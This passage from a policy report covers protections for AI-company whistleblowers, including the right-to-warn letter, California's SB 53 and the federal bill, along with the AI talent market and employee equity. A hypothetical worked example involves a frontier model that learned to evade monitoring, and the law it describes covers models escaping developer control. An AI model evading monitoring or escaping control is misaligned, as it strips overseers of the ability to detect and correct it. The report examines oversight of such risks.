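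OpenAI conceded without anyone having to threaten a mass resignation. The reports probably did the most damage to recruitment. OpenAI paid its researchers partly in equity, and a candidate who learned that the company could take back vested equity had good reason to value the offer less. Current staff had the same reason to worry, whatever they thought about AI risk. The concession was also easy to make, because OpenAI gave up a power it said it had never used and did not have to delay a model or lose a customer.

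The change should last longer than Google's weapons pledge did, since Google could delete that from its website. OpenAI cannot easily reimpose a duty on former employees after releasing them from it in writing. It could offer harsher terms to people who leave in future, but it would risk a repeat of the scandal.

Former staff still could not disclose OpenAI's confidential information. In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that the company's agreements broke federal law. According to Warren's office, they alleged that the agreements had required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers. They wanted the regulator to take enforcement action even if OpenAI was already reforming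 its contracts, to deter other AI companies from imposing a similar "code of silence".

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, 13 people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two of Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

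All four current OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still working at a frontier company. Seven months earlier, 747 OpenAI employees had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The demands were very different, but the contrast suggests that criticising management felt much riskier than supporting it.

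The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more than anyone else about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments supervised the companies effectively, they wrote, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

An incident from 2022 supports the argument. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. According to Warren's office, Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee and the press revealed it. Without the employee, the public would probably have had only Microsoft's denial.

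The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
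4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

Companies had the most to lose from the protection for publishing confidential information. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should reveal no more than necessary. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* also distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from confidential information in general. A memo showing that managers had cut a safety test short would be confidential but not a trade secret. Under the letter's terms, an employee could eventually publish the memo, but not the code used to train the model.

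Existing law did little to protect these employees, because most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. In 2024 an American company could generally train a dangerous model without breaking any law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act does protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. Sayidali and colleagues describe private-sector protections as a patchwork tied mostly to particular kinds of wrongdoing, with New York as a partial exception. An OpenAI researcher who told a regulator about a lawful but alarming experiment could therefore have broken a confidentiality agreement and had no clear protection against dismissal.

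### What companies have since adopted

Companies have moved furthest on non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI made changes, and Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind reportedly began to reconsider its own clauses only after Sofia Liguori made hers public in October 2026.

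OpenAI told senators that it introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in March 2024. That was before the signatories asked for one in the letter, so they cannot take credit for it. The hotline also offers less than they wanted, because employees must trust the company to run it properly. Warren's office asked how many reports had reached OpenAI's board and whether anyone had suffered for making one. California has since required the largest developers to have anonymous internal channels, but no law requires a channel to the kind of independent organisation that the signatories proposed.

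A culture of open criticism is harder to verify. OpenAI told the senators that its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. Google's similar policy did not reassure Liguori's colleagues. A written policy may reassure employees who already trust their managers, but others will probably judge a company by how it has treated people who complained.

No frontier company appears to have accepted the right to publish confidential information as a last resort. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the letter's principles would have covered the researchers.

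Companies have thus been more willing to let former staff express opinions than disclose evidence. A former researcher can now say that a company's safety testing is inadequate, but this is of limited use because the company can deny it and the documents that would settle the question remain confidential.

### Saunders's testimony

Saunders made the signatories' case to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He said there had been long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also accused the company of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He told the senators he had resigned because he no longer believed that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves.

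Saunders's evidence about security is the most valuable part, since it was firsthand and outsiders could not have seen what he described. He was less well placed to judge o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing. He called it the company's first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, but he had left before its release.

Saunders and other employees who had resigned doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time, and he thought every company in the industry had the same incentive to hurry. A former employee who had signed the old exit agreement would have risked losing vested equity by saying such things in public. Saunders asked the senators for legal protection for whistleblowers, a clear point of contact in government, and independent testing of models before and after release.

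Staff seem to have had more influence on legislators than on most companies. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents the protections in California's SB 53 as a response to concerns raised by staff at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for a federal law.

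### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold. More companies have probably crossed it since.

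The law gives more protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing death or injury after its developer loses control of it. It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. Other employees are protected only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation.

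It is unclear who counts as a covered employee, and a court may have to decide. LawAI thinks the term could include anyone who works on information security, because theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Contractors are generally excluded, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. According to Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

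The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 uses the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft bill (50 people or $1 billion) but doesn't require the risk to be imminent. The risk must involve a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A researcher may find it very hard to predict whether a new kind of failure would injure 40 people or 400. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

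Covered employees can take such a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. If so, the law would not protect a current employee who told a senator about weak security, as Saunders did after leaving.

SB 53 has made it easier for employees to report a broken promise. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks. Because breaking these rules is now illegal, any employee who reports a breach to the authorities is protected from retaliation. A company can still weaken its framework before doing something the old version ruled out, as long as it publishes a justification.

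An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and a court can order the company to pay their legal fees. The statute, as published by FindLaw, also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once the employee shows that their report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up.

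This matters because employers and employees usually disagree about the reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Putting the burden of proof on the company could decide such a dispute. But concerns about child safety would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee in her position would probably have to show that she reported a legal violation.

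The state can also fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of $500 million. Kokotajlo risked losing nearly 200 times the maximum fine when he refused to sign. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, but the employee has to bring it.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses each quarter with directors and officers, except those the report accuses. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but to sue for retaliation they must also have had reasonable cause for their belief. SB 53 does not forbid companies to try to identify who made a report, and an employee identified as the source of a sincere but poorly supported one might have no claim under this part of the law.

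LawAI also questions what a successful report would achieve, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law. A covered employee could therefore report a lawful but dangerous training run and keep their job without the run being stopped.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, like those Saunders described at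 OpenAI.

People could take their concerns to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or managers at their own company. Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could usually go to federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. A successful claimant would get their job back, twice their lost pay and compensation for other losses. Companies could not use employment contracts to make staff give up these rights or take disputes to arbitration first.

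The bill does not mention equity, so a court would have to decide whether compensation included unvested shares. For a well-paid researcher, those shares could be the largest loss from a dismissal.

Congress has not passed Grassley's bill. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley also tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. His bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

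Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that even the defence bill faced an uncertain future after the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. If the current Congress does not pass the protections before it ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce them. The new majority may be sympathetic, since twenty House Democrats had already asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). But Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on 1 December that it was still unclear what form the Democrats' work on AI would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

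### Protection in the European Union

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and protects family members who might suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 has no such protection for family members, which LawAI considers a serious omission because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

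The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development. Reckless conduct that is legal in California might therefore break EU law. The directive also protects some statements to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or when the public is in imminent danger, but the person must still reasonably believe that someone has broken the rules. The directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, so it would be most useful to staff employed there.

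### A worked example

Suppose a pretraining engineer in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer. The company plans to start a new training run before its safety team has found out why the previous model learned to evade monitoring. Neither the law nor the company's published framework forbids this, but the engineer thinks it is reckless.

| Law | Does it protect a report to a regulator? | Does it protect a statement to the press? |
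|---|---|---|
| SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk | Only if the engineer is a covered employee and reasonably believes that the danger meets the threshold | Not explicitly |
| California's general whistleblower law | No, because the run is lawful | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes the company is failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger | No |
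| EU whistleblower directive, if the engineer worked in an EU country | Only if the engineer reasonably believes the run breaches EU rules | Only with the same belief, and in limited circumstances |

Whether the engineer is a covered employee could depend on their job description. An engineer who only makes training faster would probably not be covered, but one who also watches the run for signs that the model is evading control would have a much better case. That engineer would then have to connect the evasion to a possible disaster on the scale that SB 53 requires, because a general belief that AI is advancing too fast is not specific enough.

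The engineer would be in a much stronger position if the company's framework had promised to explain any evasion of monitoring before the next training run. Starting the run without that explanation would then break SB 53, and any employee could report it to the attorney general without estimating how many people might die. Staff who want protection for future warnings have good reason to push for precise commitments in these frameworks. Companies have an incentive to keep the commitments vague, since that gives employees less to report.

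Speaking to a journalist would be much riskier. If the engineer's contract has no non-disparagement clause, they can say they think the company is reckless without breaching it. But they would probably breach their confidentiality agreement if they revealed the unexplained evasion, the fact that would make the warning persuasive. No California or federal provision in the table clearly stops the company from firing them for either statement. US labour law might help if the engineer and colleagues protested together about their working conditions, but it was not written to protect public warnings about dangerous technology.

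## The contest for researchers, 2025 to 2026

The engineer in the last example could also say nothing and take a job at another company. Competition for AI researchers was so intense in 2025 and 2026 that many could change jobs easily. Those who cared about safety could in principle have joined careful employers and avoided reckless ones. Anthropic, which had a reputation as the more careful company, hired far more researchers than it lost. But there is little evidence that safety was the main reason, and companies with weaker reputations for safety also kept growing.

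### The price of a bad reputation

Suppose a researcher would accept $200,000 a year less to work at a company they trust. If that company offers $800,000, a distrusted rival has to offer at least $1 million to hire the same person. The extra $200,000 is a compensating wage differential. A distrusted company with 1,000 such researchers would pay an extra $200 million a year in salaries because of its reputation, which gives it a financial reason to improve.

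However, only some researchers care enough to want extra pay, and the company only has to offer it if it needs them. If 100 researchers are available and 30 of them would want the additional $200,000, a company that needs 60 people can hire them all from the other 70 at the ordinary rate. If it needs 80, it must recruit at least ten of the 30. This costs an extra $2 million a year if it can pay those ten more than their colleagues, and $16 million if it has to pay everyone the same.

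### Do workers accept less pay for what they value?

The best-known study of researchers is about the freedom to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999; final journal version 2004), Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing a job search and compared the offers each had received. Comparing offers to the same person matters because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two. Stern found almost no relationship between salary and permission to publish across different people, but among offers to the same person, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less.

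The study was small, covering 66 biologists with 166 offers between them, and only 123 of the offers had usable salary data. More than nine in ten jobs allowed publishing, so the 25% figure depends on the few that did not.

Later work found that scientists vary widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want to give up publishing. Some would hardly do it at any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do it for no extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing. They were also more expensive to hire than others even when the employer let them publish. An AI company with an attractive mission might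 therefore get its best researchers for less than a rival would pay, but they would probably still be expensive.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested the effect of employers' values more directly, using real jobs whose applicants did not know they were in an experiment. In the first test, 434 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small tasks, stated the lowest payment they would accept for a minute's work. Those who had read about the company's charitable giving asked for an average of 14 cents, and the others asked for 15.8 cents, a difference that was only marginally significant. The effect was stronger among workers with perfect approval ratings, who normally asked for about seven cents more than others but asked for about six cents less after reading the message.

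In the second test, 79 freelancers on the website Elance bid for data-entry jobs at a real start-up. Those who had read a message saying that the start-up wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the rest. The gap shrank to around $30 when Burbano excluded the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the bidders. The message also promised customers excellent service, so she could not attribute the whole effect to social responsibility.

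Burbano's follow-up survey suggests that workers took the charitable giving as a sign that the company would treat them fairly. If AI researchers reason the same way, a reputation for honesty could help a company recruit people who never think about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's old exit agreements, for example, would have worried anyone who expected to be paid partly in shares.

In a larger study, *Polarizing Corporations*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues worked with Brazil's largest job platform to measure how much job-seekers cared about a company's environmental, social and governance practices. The job-seekers rated invented job advertisements and had a reason to answer honestly, because the team rewarded them with real advertisements that matched their preferences. *Polarization, Purpose and Profit* (2026) reports that the job-seekers valued these practices at about 10% of average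 wages. It also cites a finding that workers in more sustainable sectors earn 9% less.

*ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Brazilian job-seekers disagreed more about these practices than about any other nonwage benefit. The preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. Many AI researchers are highly educated, but that is weak grounds for applying the 10% figure to them. Giving up a tenth of an average Brazilian wage is a different decision from giving up $100,000 of a $1 million package, and a safety policy is different from a company's environmental record.

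Together, the studies make it plausible that a trusted AI company could pay some researchers noticeably less, but none of them measures what a frontier AI researcher would give up for safety.

### Meta's recruitment drive

In the summer of 2025 Meta was hiring for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. Sam Altman said on a podcast that June that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, denied that they had received such bonuses. Altman had an interest in making the people who left look greedy, and Beyer could not speak for everyone Meta approached, so the size of the largest offers remains uncertain.

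Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) counts 41 publicly reported moves between seven frontier companies from January 2025 to August 2026, 24 of them to Meta. Thirteen researchers joined Meta in June 2025 alone, including Beyer and the rest of OpenAI's three-person Zurich office. Because the count includes only reported moves, it probably overrepresents well-known researchers. Meta had published its safety framework later than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but this does not seem to have hindered its recruitment.

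Some researchers refused offers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a package from Meta worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that description of the offer. He joined Meta that October, so he evidently had no fixed objection to working there.

Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers, because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway. They may have stayed because they valued something Meta could not offer. They may also have had purely financial reasons, since Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled between March and July and they could have expected its shares to keep rising. Refusing to match also saved Anthropic money, since raising one engineer's pay would have given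 every comparable colleague a reason to ask for the same.

OpenAI was more willing to pay. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in June that the company was "recalibrating" their compensation, and in August it awarded special bonuses to many of its researchers and engineers. These payments, like the retention payments in the first worked example, did not improve safety.

### Who stays and who moves

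Two data companies have compared the main employers. SignalFire (2025) measured how many people were still at a company two years after it hired them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Researchers hired for each one who left (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
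|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 | not reported |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Zeki more recently found that Anthropic was the most common destination for researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. It attracted 25% of them, compared with 21% for Meta and 14% for OpenAI.

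SignalFire is a venture capital firm that uses its database to help its portfolio companies hire, and Zeki is a talent data company. Both benefit from the publicity a striking ranking brings, though neither has an obvious reason to favour Anthropic. SignalFire relied on what people wrote on their LinkedIn profiles, which may be out of date. It could not separate Meta's AI researchers from the rest of Meta's staff, so readers can infer little about those researchers from the 64%. Zeki also used public information and may have missed people.

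Retention rates at Anthropic and DeepMind differ by only two percentage points, and even that difference is hard to interpret. Fortune (2025) reports that companies were using strict noncompete agreements, among other methods, to keep researchers. High retention can therefore mean that people like their employer or that they would find it difficult to leave.

The ratios depend heavily on the size of the companies. Suppose one company has 2,000 engineers, another has 250, and each loses 2% of its engineers to the other. Forty people leave the larger company for the smaller one and five go the other way, a ratio of 8 to 1, even though engineers at both companies are equally likely to switch. SignalFire acknowledges that DeepMind's size and Anthropic's novelty explain part of the difference.

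Fast growth similarly raises the number of people hired for each departure, even when researchers are no more likely to stay. If a company of 1,000 researchers loses 100 in a year and still grows by 20%, it must have hired 300, or three for each one who left. If it loses the same 100 but doubles in size, it must have hired 1,100, or 11 for each one who left.

Zeki's figures allow a rough correction for growth:

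departure rate = yearly growth ÷ (people hired per departure − 1)

This gives about 7% of Anthropic's researchers leaving in a year (152% ÷ 21) and about 21% of OpenAI's (97% ÷ 4.7). These estimates are crude because they combine average growth since 2022 with hiring ratios from 2025, but they suggest that Anthropic's researchers were less likely to leave and that growth was not the whole explanation.

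OpenAI's figures matter at least as much for the question of restraint. In 2025 it was hiring between five and six researchers for each one it lost. By then it had dismissed and reinstated Altman, broken up the Superalignment team, and apologised for threatening to take back former employees' shares. These events may have made recruitment harder, but they did not stop OpenAI from growing very quickly.

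There are no comparable retention figures for 2026. SignalFire (2026) did not repeat its comparison of individual companies, but it reported that human resources and recruiting staff made up 9.2% of the workforce at frontier companies, a larger share than at the biggest technology firms. This suggests that researchers remained hard to find and keep.

### Why researchers choose an employer

SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, a culture of open debate and the popularity of Claude among developers. It did not mention safety. This was SignalFire's interpretation, as its employment records do not include motives.

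Nolan's interviews give more direct evidence of why researchers left. Three current and two former DeepMind employees attributed the recent departures to large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the prospect of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Safety was again not among the reasons given. The frustration with Google's position suggests that some researchers left because they wanted to work at a company that was ahead.

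Some also missed the freedom to do research. DeepMind had become more focused on improving and selling Gemini, and in 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab", a former engineer told Nolan. Stern's results suggest that such a change could be expensive, because scientists who had accepted lower pay partly for the freedom to publish now had less reason to accept it.

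Jeff Dean was among those who left. In August 2026, four months after Google signed its Pentagon agreement, he left to launch a start-up called Discovery Loop with three other senior researchers. Alex Turner had hoped Dean would threaten to resign over the agreement, but Nolan does not connect Dean's departure with it.

Some researchers did move because of safety. The clearest example is Jan Leike, who complained publicly about OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori also cited Google's conduct when they left DeepMind, although they were objecting to military work. These cases show that some people whom frontier companies want to employ have this preference. They cannot show how common it is, because people who leave for more money have little reason to say so publicly.

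Many well-known moves went against what the optimistic argument predicts. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the work on Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026, within a day of the Nobel laureate John Jumper leaving for Anthropic. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) counts four researchers who went from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI, including a co-founder and a chief technology officer who had worked there before. Thinking Machines' founder, Mira Murati, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman in 2023.

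A safety-minded researcher might also choose a company because it is less careful. Someone who works on catastrophic risk could reasonably expect to prevent more harm at a company with more to fix. Dylan Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI might be an example, though Alberto does not give Scandinaro's reasons. If many researchers thought this way, a reckless company would find it easier to recruit safety specialists. They might do valuable work there, but their willingness to join would put no pressure on the company to behave better before they joined.

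A version of Stern's survey could separate some of these explanations. Researchers with several offers would report each offer's salary, expected share value and freedom to publish, and how far they trusted each company on safety. One researcher's choice of a $2 million offer from Anthropic over $3 million from Meta would reveal very little, because the companies differ in so many ways. A few hundred such choices might be enough to estimate how much of the difference in pay was due to safety. At present, only the companies see large numbers of these offers, and they have no reason to publish them.

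### Why the pressure is uneven

People who do not share the preference for safety have less reason to avoid a distrusted company. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) used surveys, wage records and laboratory experiments to study jobs that people consider immoral. These jobs paid more, as the theory predicts. But people who were more willing to act immorally minded such jobs less and, in the laboratory, were more likely to take them.

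This sorting can reduce the extra pay a company with a bad reputation has to offer. The economist Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues set up experimental labour markets in which some firms exposed their workers to more risk. The riskier firms had to pay significantly higher wages, but the difference shrank when workers could move between firms, because those who minded the risk least went to the riskier firms. In work on dangerous AI, however, much of the risk falls on other people, so the workers' own tolerance for risk doesn't show whether the company should be taking it.

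Anthropic is probably the most exposed to pressure from employees, because it has recruited people who care about safety and could lose many of them at once if they stopped believing in the company. Meta has relied more on money, and a researcher who joined for a very large pay package has already shown that Meta can outbid the alternatives. The companies that most need restraining may therefore face the least pressure from the labour market.

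The companies can also afford the cost of a bad reputation. In the first example, it cost a company with 1,000 researchers $200 million a year. By Satya Nadella's estimate, hiring OpenAI's staff in 2023 could have cost Microsoft more than a hundred times as much. A company willing to spend that much would be unlikely to delay an important model to save $200 million.

Money is less effective when a team is both irreplaceable and unusually concerned about safety. Zeki found that, over a year, 19.2% of the people leaving DeepMind specialised in large language models and similar systems, compared with 15.6% of those joining. A company short of such specialists would have to take a shared demand from them seriously. But if DeepMind's managers act on the reasons its staff gave Nolan, they will raise pay or relax the publication rules. As Hirschman's point about exit implies, managers could not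 tell from the departures alone that anybody was worried about safety.

Alberto expects companies to speed up if the sorting continues, as their frightened employees leave and the enthusiasts remain. His essay is partly playful. It assumes that the people who left had been slowing the work down, but Shaya Zarkesh's account of Anthropic suggests this is not always true.

### Reputation and conduct

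Even if a reputation for safety helps a company recruit, recruitment may not make the company safer, because candidates respond to what they believe about an employer. Freelancers bid less to work for Burbano's start-up when it stated an intention to be socially responsible, though they had no evidence that it had acted on that intention. Wiblin's argument has the same gap, because a company that is afraid of looking like "the bad guys" to its staff can either change its behaviour or be more secretive about it.

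The incentive to behave well depends on whether people would find out:

expected cost of cutting a corner = chance that candidates find out × cost of the lost reputation

Suppose a safety test would cost a company $50 million in delay, and its good reputation saves it $200 million in pay, a saving it would lose if candidates learned it had skipped the test. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected cost of skipping is $20 million, so the company skips the test. At 40%, the expected cost is $80 million, so the company does the test. The two options cost the same at 25%.

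OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a company can keep a reputation for supporting safety research for months without living up to it. OpenAI promised the team computing power, and the first press reports that the team had not received it came ten months later. Anyone who joined in the meantime because of the promise could not have checked from outside whether the company was keeping it.

Competition for recruits should therefore do most to encourage safety work that outsiders can see. Amodei's example of the labour market working was interpretability research, which companies publish. A candidate can read the papers and talk to the researchers, but has no way of knowing whether managers shortened a test or overruled somebody who wanted to delay a launch. Those decisions may matter more to whether the company causes a catastrophe.

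Candidates may also ignore conduct they can see. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped its promise to pause, and Jumper joined the company in June. Two of his colleagues from AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, followed soon after. They may have agreed with the new policy, thought Anthropic was still the most careful employer available, or gone there for the science or the shares. The hiring ratio of 22 to 1 dates from 2025, so it cannot show whether the change put anyone off.

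Retention is a better test of a company's conduct than recruitment, because current employees know more about the company than candidates do. Zeki's figures imply that about 7% of Anthropic's staff left each year, and more would presumably have left if they had found that its reputation was false. But employees may not know what happens on other teams, and those who joined early would have had to give up a great deal of money to leave.

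## Company shares and the cost of leaving

Share-based pay can affect dissent at OpenAI and Anthropic. Unvested shares make resigning expensive, because staff give them up when they leave. Shares that staff still hold give them a financial interest in whatever raises the price, which may include releasing models faster. But staff who have already sold shares can more easily afford to leave, or to say something that might get them dismissed.

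### Equity at OpenAI

Until October 2025, OpenAI's staff held "profit participation units", which entitled them to part of the future profits of its commercial subsidiary. OpenAI replaced the units with ordinary shares when it restructured that month.

New recruits at OpenAI once had to wait a year for their first instalment of equity, a common arrangement known as a vesting cliff. The company shortened the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it in December, the Wall Street Journal reported. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that new people should be able to take risks without fearing dismissal before they had received any equity. The change probably had more to do with recruitment than with dissent, but a recruit who objects to something in their fifth month now risks losing less equity.

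OpenAI's tender offer, which the board crisis had put in doubt, went ahead in early 2024. That June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of equity in its tender offers, but former employees only $2 million. An employee who resigned could therefore lose the chance to sell $8 million of vested equity. Later that month, OpenAI said it would treat both groups the same.

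The later sales were much larger in total. According to press reports citing unnamed sources, SoftBank bought about $1.5 billion of shares from staff in late 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion. A group of investors bought another $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion.

OpenAI had still not gone public in December 2026. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that it filed confidentially for a listing in June and that people expect the listing by early 2027. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety.

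### Equity at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff hold equity mainly as options and restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is a right to buy a share at a price the company sets when it grants the option. An RSU is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions. Staff held about 1.8 billion options, with an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026).

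Most of the gains on the options were already safe from forfeiture. At the end of September 2026, the options were worth $119 billion more than staff would have to pay for the shares, and about $73 billion of that had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Few of the RSUs had vested. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* says that most of them require four years' service, and that staff could not receive any of the shares before the company listed. If Anthropic had listed on 30 June, it would have recorded $2.9 billion of RSU costs for work already done, compared with the $23.7 billion it expected to record over the following years. These accounting figures are only a rough guide to how much had vested. Early employees probably hold most of the options with low exercise prices, so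 recent recruits should worry more about forfeiting shares if they leave.

Anthropic arranged at least two share sales before it listed. In 2025, The Information reported that people with two years' service could sell up to 20% of their equity, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (February 2026) cited one unnamed source on plans for another sale. Anthropic confirmed in its stock-market filing that it had completed a tender offer in April. Current and former employees and some other shareholders sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

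Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The next day the company closed its offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), more than three times the April price. At $83, the staff's holdings were worth about $232 billion, or an average of $44 million per employee, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026).

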